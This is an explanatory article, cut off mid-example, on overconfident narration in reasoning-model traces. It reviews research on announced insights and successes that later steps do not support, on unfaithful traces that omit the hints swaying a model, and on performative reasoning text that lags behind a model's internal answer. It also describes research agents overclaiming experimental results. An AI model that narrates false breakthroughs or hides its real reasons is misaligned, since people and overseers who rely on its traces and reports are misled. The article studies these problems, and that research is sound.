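# Overconfident narration in reasoning models: why they announce surprises and breakthroughs that later steps do not support

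## What is overconfident narration in a reasoning trace?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. That written work is its reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and kept its traces private. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone could read. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues annotated 400 of them in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) and found a regular pattern in which the model restates the problem, works through to a first answer, goes back over that answer one or more times (often after a "Wait" or an "Alternatively") and then commits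 to a final one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces from their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, so much of the direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and smaller open models.

Much of the training of reasoning models uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. A false remark in the middle of an attempt is therefore not penalized if the final answer is right. False remarks about progress can do more damage when they come from a research agent, a language model that uses tools such as a code interpreter to plan, run and write up experiments over many steps, because a person may act on the write-up without reading the steps.

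### Surprise, insight and success

An announcement is a sentence that presents a step as surprising, important or successful. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes some real examples, although it was not looking for them. The researchers gave logic puzzles to small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and listed the sentences to which each model had assigned the lowest probability. The smallest model's list includes "Good.", "That fits.", "That works." and "That's settled." The researchers did not count how often such sentences occur or check whether they were true.

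Expressions of surprise, such as "interesting" or "that's unexpected", imply that there was some reason to expect a different result. If the trace contains no such reason and a reader can't supply one, the expression adds no information.

An announcement of insight ("aha, the key is ...") amounts to a prediction that this step will make the rest of the problem easier, so nobody can fully judge it when it appears.

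Announcements of success ("this confirms", "that works") imply a test that could have failed. Often the test is weak. In one trace that Marjanović and colleagues print, the model works out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches the right answer, 3, then rereads the phrase "half that much", reaches 3 again, rereads it once more and writes "I think I'm confident now." The remark is harmless, but the rereadings added no new evidence. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that this constant re-examination does not show the faithful monitoring of progress that people do when they solve problems.

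Repeated checks of this kind are common. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the stretches between one candidate answer and the next reaffirmed the earlier answer, and mostly less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Much of this reaffirmation is harmless, since a model that is usually right at the first attempt has little to correct. But the 90% also includes wrong answers that the model rechecked and kept. The study tracked answers rather than wording, so it doesn't measure how often models announce that a check has succeeded.

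Researchers mostly use the phrase "aha moment" for something other than overconfident narration. DeepSeek's developers applied it to the way DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, began to reconsider its earlier work, and *AhaPro* (2026) recounts how "wait" and open reconsideration in general came to be called aha moments. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as a change of approach in mid-trace that coincides with a gain in performance. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines "breakthrough moments" without regard to wording. Its method is to cut the trace at various points, have the model finish it afresh several times from each, and find where the share of correct finishes first becomes high. Excited wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trace to meet either of these last two standards.

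### The definition, with an invented example

Overconfident narration is an announcement that implies more than the preceding steps establish and that later steps fail to support. These two conditions exclude careful statements that a later complication overturns and bold hunches that the model goes on to prove. Later steps can fail to support an announcement by contradicting it or by never using it, so a "key insight" that the trace never uses again qualifies. A wrong guess presented as a guess, such as "maybe this is always prime", does not count because it commits the model to very little.

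In an invented example, a user asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The model computes the values for n = 0 to 10, which are 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71, 83, 97, 113, 131 and 151. All eleven are prime, and the model then writes "Interesting."

That word is fair, because the run of primes does need explaining. The formula gives only odd numbers, and 24 of the 56 odd numbers from 41 to 151 are prime. If the values were picked at random from those odd numbers, eleven primes in a row would turn up about once in 11,000 tries. The problem is in the sentences that follow.

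| Point in the trace | Overconfident wording | Wording that the steps support |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 to 10 all give primes | "Aha, the key is that this is always prime." | "Prime for the eleven values tried. Is there a reason for it to continue?" |
| n = 11 and n = 12 give 173 and 197, both prime | "This confirms it." | "Two more cases agree, which is still no proof." |
| n = 40 gives 1681 | "Prime again, as expected." | "1681 = 41², so the claim is false." |

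Eleven cases cannot establish a claim about infinitely many. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a model that tested 29 further values would have had more reason to sound certain and would still have been wrong. It could have found the flaw at once by examining the terms of the formula. At n = 41, every term is a multiple of 41, so the total is too. At n = 40, the sum is 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41.

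The trace can now end in two ways. The model may recognise that 1681 is 41², withdraw the claim and answer "no, it fails at n = 40". The answer is then correct, and the overconfident narration has only wasted some text. Or the model may keep the claim, either because it wrongly calls 1681 prime or because it stops before reaching n = 40, and tell the user that the formula gives a prime for every n. That answer contains an overclaim, a statement stronger than the recorded evidence supports. When a research agent does this with an experiment instead of a formula, it is informally called "eureka-ing".

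### What it is not

Hallucination usually means that a model presents invented facts as real ones. The prime trace contains no invented facts up to n = 12, since the arithmetic is right and all thirteen numbers are prime, but the model concludes more than these results support. Flattery, or sycophancy, requires a user whose views the model can echo, and the user in the example expressed no view.

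Overconfident narration is a different defect from omission, in which a model leaves its real reasons out of the trace, and either can occur without the other. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment on omission in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently didn't mention them in their traces.

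The two defects sometimes occur together. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 traces in which reasoning models miscounted. In 434 of them, a reader cannot derive the number given from the visible working. Some of these traces break off. In others, the model narrates a count without doing any arithmetic, or announces success without a test by endorsing a number that appeared before the counting began.

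A more basic objection is that it may be a mistake to read traces for their meaning at all. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, holds that the words of a trace, including an "aha", may be incidental to the computation that produces the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives this view some support, reporting measurements in which many steps of a trace look useful but have almost no effect on the answer. If that is right, "overconfident" is a poor description of the model's inner state. The definition above still applies because it compares sentences within the same trace and assumes nothing about what happens inside the model, and "This confirms it" misleads a reader who takes it at face value regardless of what produced it.

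### How to score announcements

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. If a well-calibrated model says it is "80% sure" of each of a hundred statements, about eighty should be correct. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines calibration the same way for a model's answers. But "aha" doesn't come with a percentage, so researchers have tried several ways to measure calibration without one.

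The simplest way to assign a number to a confidence phrase is to measure how often the answers containing it are correct. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses this method. If a model writes "I am certain" in 50 answers and 30 are correct, the phrase gets a confidence of 0.6 for that model on that set of questions. The number may be different on another set. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the internal confidence behind such phrases changes with the task and its difficulty, and that models struggle to keep the confidence levels of different phrases distinct.

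*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence a model expresses in each step of a trace with its internal confidence in that step. A second model rates how decisive the step's wording is, D, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate internal confidence, C, on the same scale and score the step as 1 − |D − C|, so a step worded at 0.9 with an internal confidence of 0.5 scores 0.6. They estimated C in three ways: from the model's internal activations, from its token probabilities, and by regenerating the step ten times to see how often it came out consistent. The three estimates often disagreed about the same trace, which is a reason to distrust any one of them.

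On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, a small DeepSeek model answered 6.3% correctly, while its steps averaged 0.68 for decisiveness, close to its 0.72 average across all five test sets. Most steps in a trace are routine, so firm wording may be justified even when the final answer is wrong. In the same study, Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of the model's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated from activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. A trace is therefore not overconfident throughout, and any overconfidence has to be looked for in particular sentences.

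The natural way to check an announced surprise or breakthrough is to compare it with the steps recorded in the trace, rather than with the model's internal certainty, because a model can be certain and wrong.

1. Mark every announcement in the trace and note whether it expresses surprise, insight or success.
2. Write down its claim as a statement that someone could check, with the scope spelled out. "Aha, always prime" becomes "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 upwards".
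3. With the later steps covered up, judge whether the earlier steps establish the claim.
4. Uncover the rest and record whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or never returns to it, and whether the claim reaches the final answer.

The rate of overconfident narration is the share of announcements that fail at both step 3 and step 4. In the prime trace, "interesting" passes and the other two announcements fail before the model reaches n = 40, so the rate is two in three. This rate needs a baseline, which is how often unannounced claims from the same traces fail the same steps. If those claims fail just as often, the model reasons badly and its failures have little to do with the announcements.

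Matching words by program would take much less effort than step 2 but give worse results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses this method on the closing messages of customer-service agents in runs known to have failed. One pattern matches phrases that claim completion, another matches admissions of failure, and a message that matches only the first counts as a false success. The method works tolerably because the failures are already known. Even so, the first pattern matches "has been" on its own, which also occurs in "your request has been denied".

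A literature search in October 2026 found no study that counts words such as "interesting" or "breakthrough" in reasoning traces and then checks the claims they introduce. The closest is *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025), which compares the accuracy of responses whose traces contain a given word with the average accuracy. It uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of questions, one moderately hard and one very hard. Words of doubt and difficulty, such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard", were associated with wrong answers. Only "so" was consistently associated with right answers, which the paper attributes to chance. Words of doubt therefore seem to be somewhat informative about accuracy, and confident words less so. But the method checks only the final answer, so it would count "aha" asað accompanying a correct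 result in the trace that withdraws its claim about primes.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying the vocabulary of insight. Four models labeled what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and wrote 30,300 brief justifications, one for each label. Words from a standard "insight" category, such as "think", "know" and "realize", were more frequent in justifications for wrong labels. Ahtisham and colleagues interpret this as the model narrating its own thinking instead of giving an argument. That interpretation is shaky because the texts are justifications written on request, not reasoning traces, and they are about teaching. In one of the paper's examples of a faulty justification, "explanation of their thinking" refers to the students' thinking.

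## Do announced "aha" moments lead to better answers?

The best-known "aha" in a reasoning trace comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding successful attempts without giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate. During training it began to revisit its earlier steps, and one trace included the words "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". The developers presented this as reflection that the model had developed on its own.

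Yang and colleagues describe two early replies that complicated this account. In a February 2025 blog post titled *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported self-reflection at "epoch 0", before training had changed the model. The reward may have made the habit more common, but it didn't create it. Tian Xie and colleagues ran a similar training and got elaborate self-correction without the exclamations, so a model can reconsider its work without announcing it. The dispute was about where the habit comes from, and it left open whether traces with such moments end in better answers.

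### A million traces, mostly from a small model

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, by Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, takes up that question. They define an "aha" moment by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A problem yields an "aha" moment at a given checkpoint if three conditions hold:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's share of right answers to this problem was below a threshold δ₁.
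2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces with a strategy shift (a change of approach in mid-trace) was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At this checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than all traces taken together, by more than δ₃. In symbols, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

Suppose a model has always failed a problem and has never shifted its approach. At the next checkpoint it makes eight attempts. Two contain a shift and are right, and the other six contain no shift and are wrong. P(correct | shift) is 1 and P(correct) is 0.25, so the gain is 0.75 and the problem qualifies. It would qualify even if the shifts had contributed nothing, because the third condition compares different attempts rather than the same attempt with and without its shift.

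To get the checkpoints, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained their own models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which favors attempts that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, separately on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player moves vehicles to let one car out. Every 50 training steps, the model attempted each test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses words. This produced 723,200 traces. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, added 320,000 traces on mathematics.

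Training improved the small model only modestly, from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords. It stayed at almost zero on Rush Hour.

The strategy-shift detector works in two stages. A program first searches the trace for phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". If it finds none, the trace counts as having no shift. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning model actually revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or changing method. Doubtful cases count as no shift.

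On 20 mathematics traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority vote of human annotators 18 times, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The annotators agreed with each other much less, at 70% on average and a kappa of 0.42. It is evidently hard to distinguish a new approach from a small repair. Twenty traces are also a small sample for validating a detector that labeled a million.

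In one trace from the annotators' questionnaire, a model is asked how many values a can take if a and b are whole numbers with a < b, greatest common divisor 210, and least common multiple 210³. The model first derives a = b = 210. It then writes that this doesn't answer the question because a must be smaller than b, starts again with all combinations of exponents, and concludes that there are infinitely many values. GPT-4o labeled this a shift, although both answers were wrong. The correct answer is 8.

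### Accuracy with and without a shift

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. The table shows the results by model and task, including those for two outside models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested for comparison.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
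| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the smallest model, the paper also pools the three tasks and reports that 2.57% of traces with a shift were right, against 16.44% of the others. This contrast is misleading because the shift rates imply that about 46,000 of the roughly 55,000 shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed approach or not. Without Rush Hour, the figures are 15.0% and 27.9%. The gap in percentage points is nearly as wide as before, but a trace with a shift is now about half as likely to be right as one without, instead of less than a sixth as likely. Pooling also hides the fact that traces with a shift did better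 on the crosswords.

Even within one task, the raw gap may only reflect difficulty, since hard problems could produce both more shifts and more wrong answers. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore fitted regressions with problem fixed effects, which essentially compare attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, this reduced the gap from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3, so roughly half of the apparent harm came from the mix of problems. The remaining gap is still far larger than chance would produce. The larger models show the same pattern, with corrected gaps of 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.3 for Llama 3.1-8B.

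The crossword advantage fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.26), and at the highest temperature it became a disadvantage of 3.1 points. There were only about 1,000 crossword shifts, on 130 clues.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested whether shifts help late in training or when the model is unsure. They found no sign that shifts became helpful later in training. For uncertainty, they looked at the fifth of traces with the highest entropy, where the model spread its probability over many possible next words. In mathematics, their regression showed no reliable effect of shifts in this group, good or bad, while in the other four-fifths shifts were clearly associated with wrong answers.

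"Aha" moments in the strict three-part sense were even rarer. With the thresholds that performed best in the paper's search, they made up at most 0.57% of problem-checkpoint pairs in mathematics.

The paper calls shifts "generally harmful to accuracy", but this kind of comparison can't establish that they cause harm. Fixed effects remove differences between problems, but not differences between attempts at the same problem. If a model tends to change approach after an attempt has already gone wrong, shifts will accompany wrong answers even if they do no harm or save a few attempts. The abstract more carefully calls shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". In a separate experiment, instructing the smallest model to reconsider improved its mathematics answers, which is further evidence against the view that shifts cause the accuracy gap.

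Two of the instructions make the symptom interpretation more plausible. The crossword instructions told the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever one of its checks failed, so a shift in that task is partly a sign of a failed check. The mathematics instructions limited the model to 750 tokens (a few hundred words), so a model that abandoned a method halfway had little room to complete another.

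### Two shift rates for DeepSeek-R1

The models' small size matters less if DeepSeek-R1, which made the phrase "aha moment" famous, behaves the same way. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* gives two incompatible sets of figures for how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shifts. The main text reports shifts in 0.00–0.25% of its mathematics traces and says that so few cases make the accuracy comparison unstable. The summary table gives 4.96%, and an appendix table lists between 188 and 207 shifts per 4,000 traces at five temperatures, or 4.70–5.17%.

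The tables are probably right. The appendix counts for the four temperatures the summary covers add up to 793 shifts in 16,000 traces, or 4.96%. The main text gives much lower figures but cites the same appendix table. A sentence in the appendix also says DeepSeek-R1's Rush Hour results are not yet available, although the table contains them, so parts of the text seem to date from an earlier version of the analysis.

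The higher rate gives enough shifts for a comparison, and answers were again less accurate with a shift (20.4% correct) than without one (54.3%). This comparison does not correct for problem difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, which is strange because it is a far larger model. The answer format or a length limit may have spoiled many of its attempts, in which case these traces are a poor guide to how it reasons in ordinary use.

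These figures count shifts, and an "aha" without a change of approach doesn't qualify as one. The cue phrases printed in the paper include a few that announce a discovery, such as "turns out" and "I now realize", but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro don't report results by phrase. Their study therefore covers announcements of insight only when they come with a change of approach, and it doesn't measure announcements of surprise or success.

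### Which habits go with right answers

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behavior, in models that other developers had already trained. The team collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images. Some were reasoning models and the rest were ordinary models, mostly from the same families. GPT-4o checked each trace for nine habits, such as planning, citing evidence and correcting an earlier step.

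Their main measure is Behavioral Lift, the accuracy of traces that show a habit minus the accuracy of traces that don't:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

If 70% of the traces with a habit are right and 60% of those without it are, the habit's Lift is +10 points. Nyandwi and colleagues found that the habits more frequent in reasoning models are not the ones with high Lift.

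| Habit | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift, text questions | Lift, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% of traces | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning | about the same in both | about the same in both | +79.6 | +72.2 |

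Longer traces give any habit more chances to appear, but when Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces of similar length, the three habits that reasoning models show more often mostly remained more common. Models can also acquire these habits without reinforcement learning. A version of the open model OLMo-3-7B that had so far been trained only on example reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, compared with 1.0% for a version trained on ordinary instructions. This fits Liu and colleagues' point that the reward is not the only possible source of reflective language.

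The test for the last habit in the table comes closest of any in these studies to measuring overconfident narration, because clearly overconfident traces fail it. Reasoning models passed no more often than ordinary ones. They passed 66.1% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.9% for ordinary models, and 40.9% of the time on a broad set of knowledge questions, compared with 46.7%. Learning to reason at length apparently had not improved how these models express confidence. However, each label covers a whole trace, and underconfident traces also fail, so the number of failures is not a count of false breakthroughs.

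The Lift of nearly 80 points is harder to accept. On text questions, 99.6% of the traces that passed were right, against 20.0% of those that failed. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the traces, and a firmly worded trace that reaches a wrong answer looks overconfident to anyone who knows the right one. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that very few lucky guesses (right answers from faulty reasoning) passed, 3.4% on text questions, so the label must reflect more than correctness. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, with the same information, and a judge that rates a trace poorly on one label is likely to rate it poorly on the other. Traces that pass are probably still right more often than those that fail, but by less than 80 points.

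The two studies seem to disagree about self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues had a single model, Qwen3-4B, answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, so they too could compare attempts at the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, traces with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without one. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro had found that traces with a shift were right 8 points less often.

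The results differ partly because the two studies counted different things. Nyandwi and colleagues counted fixing an arithmetic slip as a self-correction, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told their annotators to ignore small fixes and look for a change of method. A model that repairs a slip is usually still on a workable path, but one that abandons its method may not be. The studies also used different models. Qwen3-4B solves about 85% of such problems and had thousands of tokens in which to finish. The judge could also see the right answer, which may have made it more likely to credit corrections that led there. The published data don't show how much each difference contributes.

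Nyandwi and colleagues also come closer to comparing only attempts that went wrong somewhere, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's data don't allow. Among 4,778 traces with at least one detected reasoning failure, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. This suggests that the self-corrections repaired real errors, although the failures include lucky guesses, which are right by definition and make the result harder to interpret. The benefit may also shrink in larger models. On mathematics problems with images, the Lift of self-correction fell from 30.0 points in a model with 2 billion parameters to 5.9 in one with 32 billion.

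Unlike correction, doubt mainly indicates that a question is hard. Its negative Lift almost vanished (+0.6 points) when the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answered the same question repeatedly. Question difficulty may also explain why Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that words like "stuck" were associated with wrong answers.

When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. A prompt that asked it to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and watch for missing information raised accuracy to 90.6%. But the share of traces with well-matched confidence rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%, so better-matched confidence is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

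*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), a smaller study, divides 500 traces from five open models into episodes such as reading, verifying and answering, and uses the transitions between them to predict whether the answer is right. Traces that went straight from reading the problem to a check, or from an answer to a check, were more often correct. This is also a correlation, and it concerns the act of checking rather than statements that a check has succeeded.

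### "Aha" language and hard problems

Yang and colleagues make the most favorable case for the "aha" language itself. They compared four small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output with four ordinary models from the Qwen and Llama families, using two puzzles with adjustable difficulty. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 90 from 2, 26 and 38 (2 × 26 + 38). In Knights and Knaves, it works out who is lying from what each person says about the others.

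They measured the tone of a trace at the start of each sentence by separately adding up the probabilities the model gave to conversational openings such as "Wait" and "Hmm" (P_A) and to plain ones such as "First" and "Calculate" (P_R). Their score, ln(P_A / P_R), is zero when the two kinds are equally likely and about 1.1 when a conversational opening is three times as likely.

The average score rose with difficulty in both groups. It stayed below zero in the ordinary models but rose above zero on the harder puzzles in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. These R1-trained models also broke down less often on hard puzzles. At most difficulty levels, they almost never mixed languages or repeated the same line of reasoning until they reached the length limit. They repeated phrases more than the ordinary models on easy puzzles and less on the hardest ones. Yang and colleagues conclude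 that the "aha moment" helps a model finish its reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Training on DeepSeek-R1's output changes a model's tone, but it also teaches the model to produce long traces, try alternatives and recheck its work. Any of these habits could prevent a breakdown on a hard puzzle, and the conversational openings could accompany them without helping. A trace can also finish without a breakdown and still reach a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues didn't test one model on the same puzzles with and without the conversational openings, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

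## Does an announcement reflect a change inside the model?

An "aha" that doesn't improve accuracy could still be informative if it accompanies a change in the answer the model is going to give, because a reader could then use it to follow the model's progress. But it might instead be a learned phrase, common at that point in worked solutions, that the model produces whether or not anything has changed. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, so researchers examine the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) or alter part of the trace and check whether the answer changes.

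### Three readings of an unfinished trace

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues cut traces off at many points and tried to tell, at each point, which answer the model would end up giving. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions were multiple-choice with four options. Some came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge that often needs only recall, and the rest from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps of inference. The researchers read each unfinished trace in three ways:

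1. A probe, which is a small classifier, takes the activations up to that point and assigns a probability to each option. The researchers trained it to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong.
2. For a forced early answer, the researchers end the reasoning on the spot, write the opening of the answer for the model and record the probability it gives to each letter.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the question and the text so far. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question, but to infer from the wording which option the trace favors, and to return "N/A" if there is no clear sign.

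On MMLU, the second model could name the answer only much later than the probe could, which suggests that the text lagged behind the computation. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 beat chance while the model was still processing the question, and its accuracy averaged 88% over all points in the trace. When the model was forced to answer early, its answer often matched its final choice too. In one trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

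On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers improved gradually, and the second model improved along with them, so the written steps seem to have contributed more to those answers. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output also had a smaller gap on MMLU, which fits the idea that a weaker model depends more on its written steps.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, which does not necessarily mean the model has settled on it. The probe was not just solving the questions itself, because one trained on randomly assigned answers scored 28%, about the level of chance. For GPQA, the researchers reused the probe they had trained on MMLU, and its accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 68%. Some of the gradual rise on GPQA could come from that poorer fit, but the forced answers, which need no training, also rose gradually.

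### Turning points in confident traces

The results so far show that a trace can leave out the fact that the model already favors an answer. Announcements may do the reverse and describe a change that has not taken place. To look for this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of turning point: backtracks ("No, that's wrong"), realizations ("I just realized", "I see now") and reconsiderations ("Hmm", "But wait"). They then selected the MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout, which were 215 of 522 for DeepSeek-R1 and 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS. Any turning point in these traces occurred without a change of answer that the probe could detect.

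| Turning points per step | DeepSeek-R1, confident throughout | DeepSeek-R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. A twofold difference in rate is much weaker than that. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the traces outside the confident group contained about 85% of the turning points, but also about 72% of the steps. Not all of those traces contained a large shift, because they would include any that began at 85% confidence and climbed steadily.

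Of the three, realizations are the closest to an announced insight. They appeared once every 250 steps in DeepSeek-R1's confident traces and about once every 110 steps elsewhere. In GPT-OSS's confident traces, they appeared once every 500 steps, a sixth of the rate elsewhere. The GPT-OSS difference is the best evidence here that an "aha" tends to accompany real uncertainty or a real change of answer, but it probably rests on few cases because realizations were so rare in the confident traces.

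Two features of the comparison may also make turning points look more closely tied to changes inside the model than they are. First, it compares different questions, and an easy question is likely to produce both a confident probe and a trace with few second thoughts. Second, Gemini was instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, so it should have excluded any excited "aha" after which the argument carried on as before, which is the kind of announcement least likely to reflect a change inside the model.

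If announcements reflect changes of belief, the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between one step and the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the main text reports that turning points tended to come before shifts, which would mean that the model announced a change before its belief changed. But the appendix also reports reconsiderations in 59% of the MMLU windows that followed a shift, against 35% of the others, and the opposite trend on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the window size or the threshold also changed the pattern. They conclude that there is no consistent link at this scale, so their later remark that sudden realizations "typically"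 reflect genuine updates goes further than the timing data support.

In individual traces, the text and the probe can still match closely. In one example, the question was what a print command written in Python 2 style would output in Python 3. The probe rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

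### Changing the model's confidence directly

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, intervened in the activations of three open models with 32 billion parameters. They located every sentence in which a trace proposes an answer, added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after it, and recorded the number the model gave. They then averaged the activations separately for points of high and low confidence and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a vector that they could add to the activations, or subtract from them, while the model was running, a technique called steering.

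The vector changed the model's stated confidence, as intended, and also how likely the model was to hesitate. Subtracting it just after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. This is causal evidence that "wait" depends on something in the model that resembles confidence and is not purely a habit of style.

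Confidence is evidently not the only influence on whether a model stops at an answer. Without steering, the rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was a modest 0.22 within a trace, where the data allowed a maximum of about 0.57. Hesitation also seldom led to a different answer. In 84–89% of traces the model proposed only one answer, which it then repeated five to nine times on average. Kang and colleagues found the same tendency in mathematics, and found that models reflected more on easier problems than on hard ones. That is some evidence against the view that second thoughts signal doubt, although their count included routine rechecks, which Gemini's instructions in *Reasoning Theater* would have excluded.

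### The True Thinking Score

None of this establishes whether the announced step affects the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* uses a measure called the True Thinking Score to estimate how much each step of a trace affects the answer.

The researchers make the model answer immediately after the step and record its confidence in the answer it gives at the end of the full trace. Then they alter the step, usually by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, and record the confidence again. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. The difference between the two readings is the effect of the step. They measure it once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well, because a step can look useless merely because earlier text already contains the same information. The score is the average size of the two effects:

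TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Here is an invented example:

| Earlier steps | Confidence with the step as written | Confidence with the step altered | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

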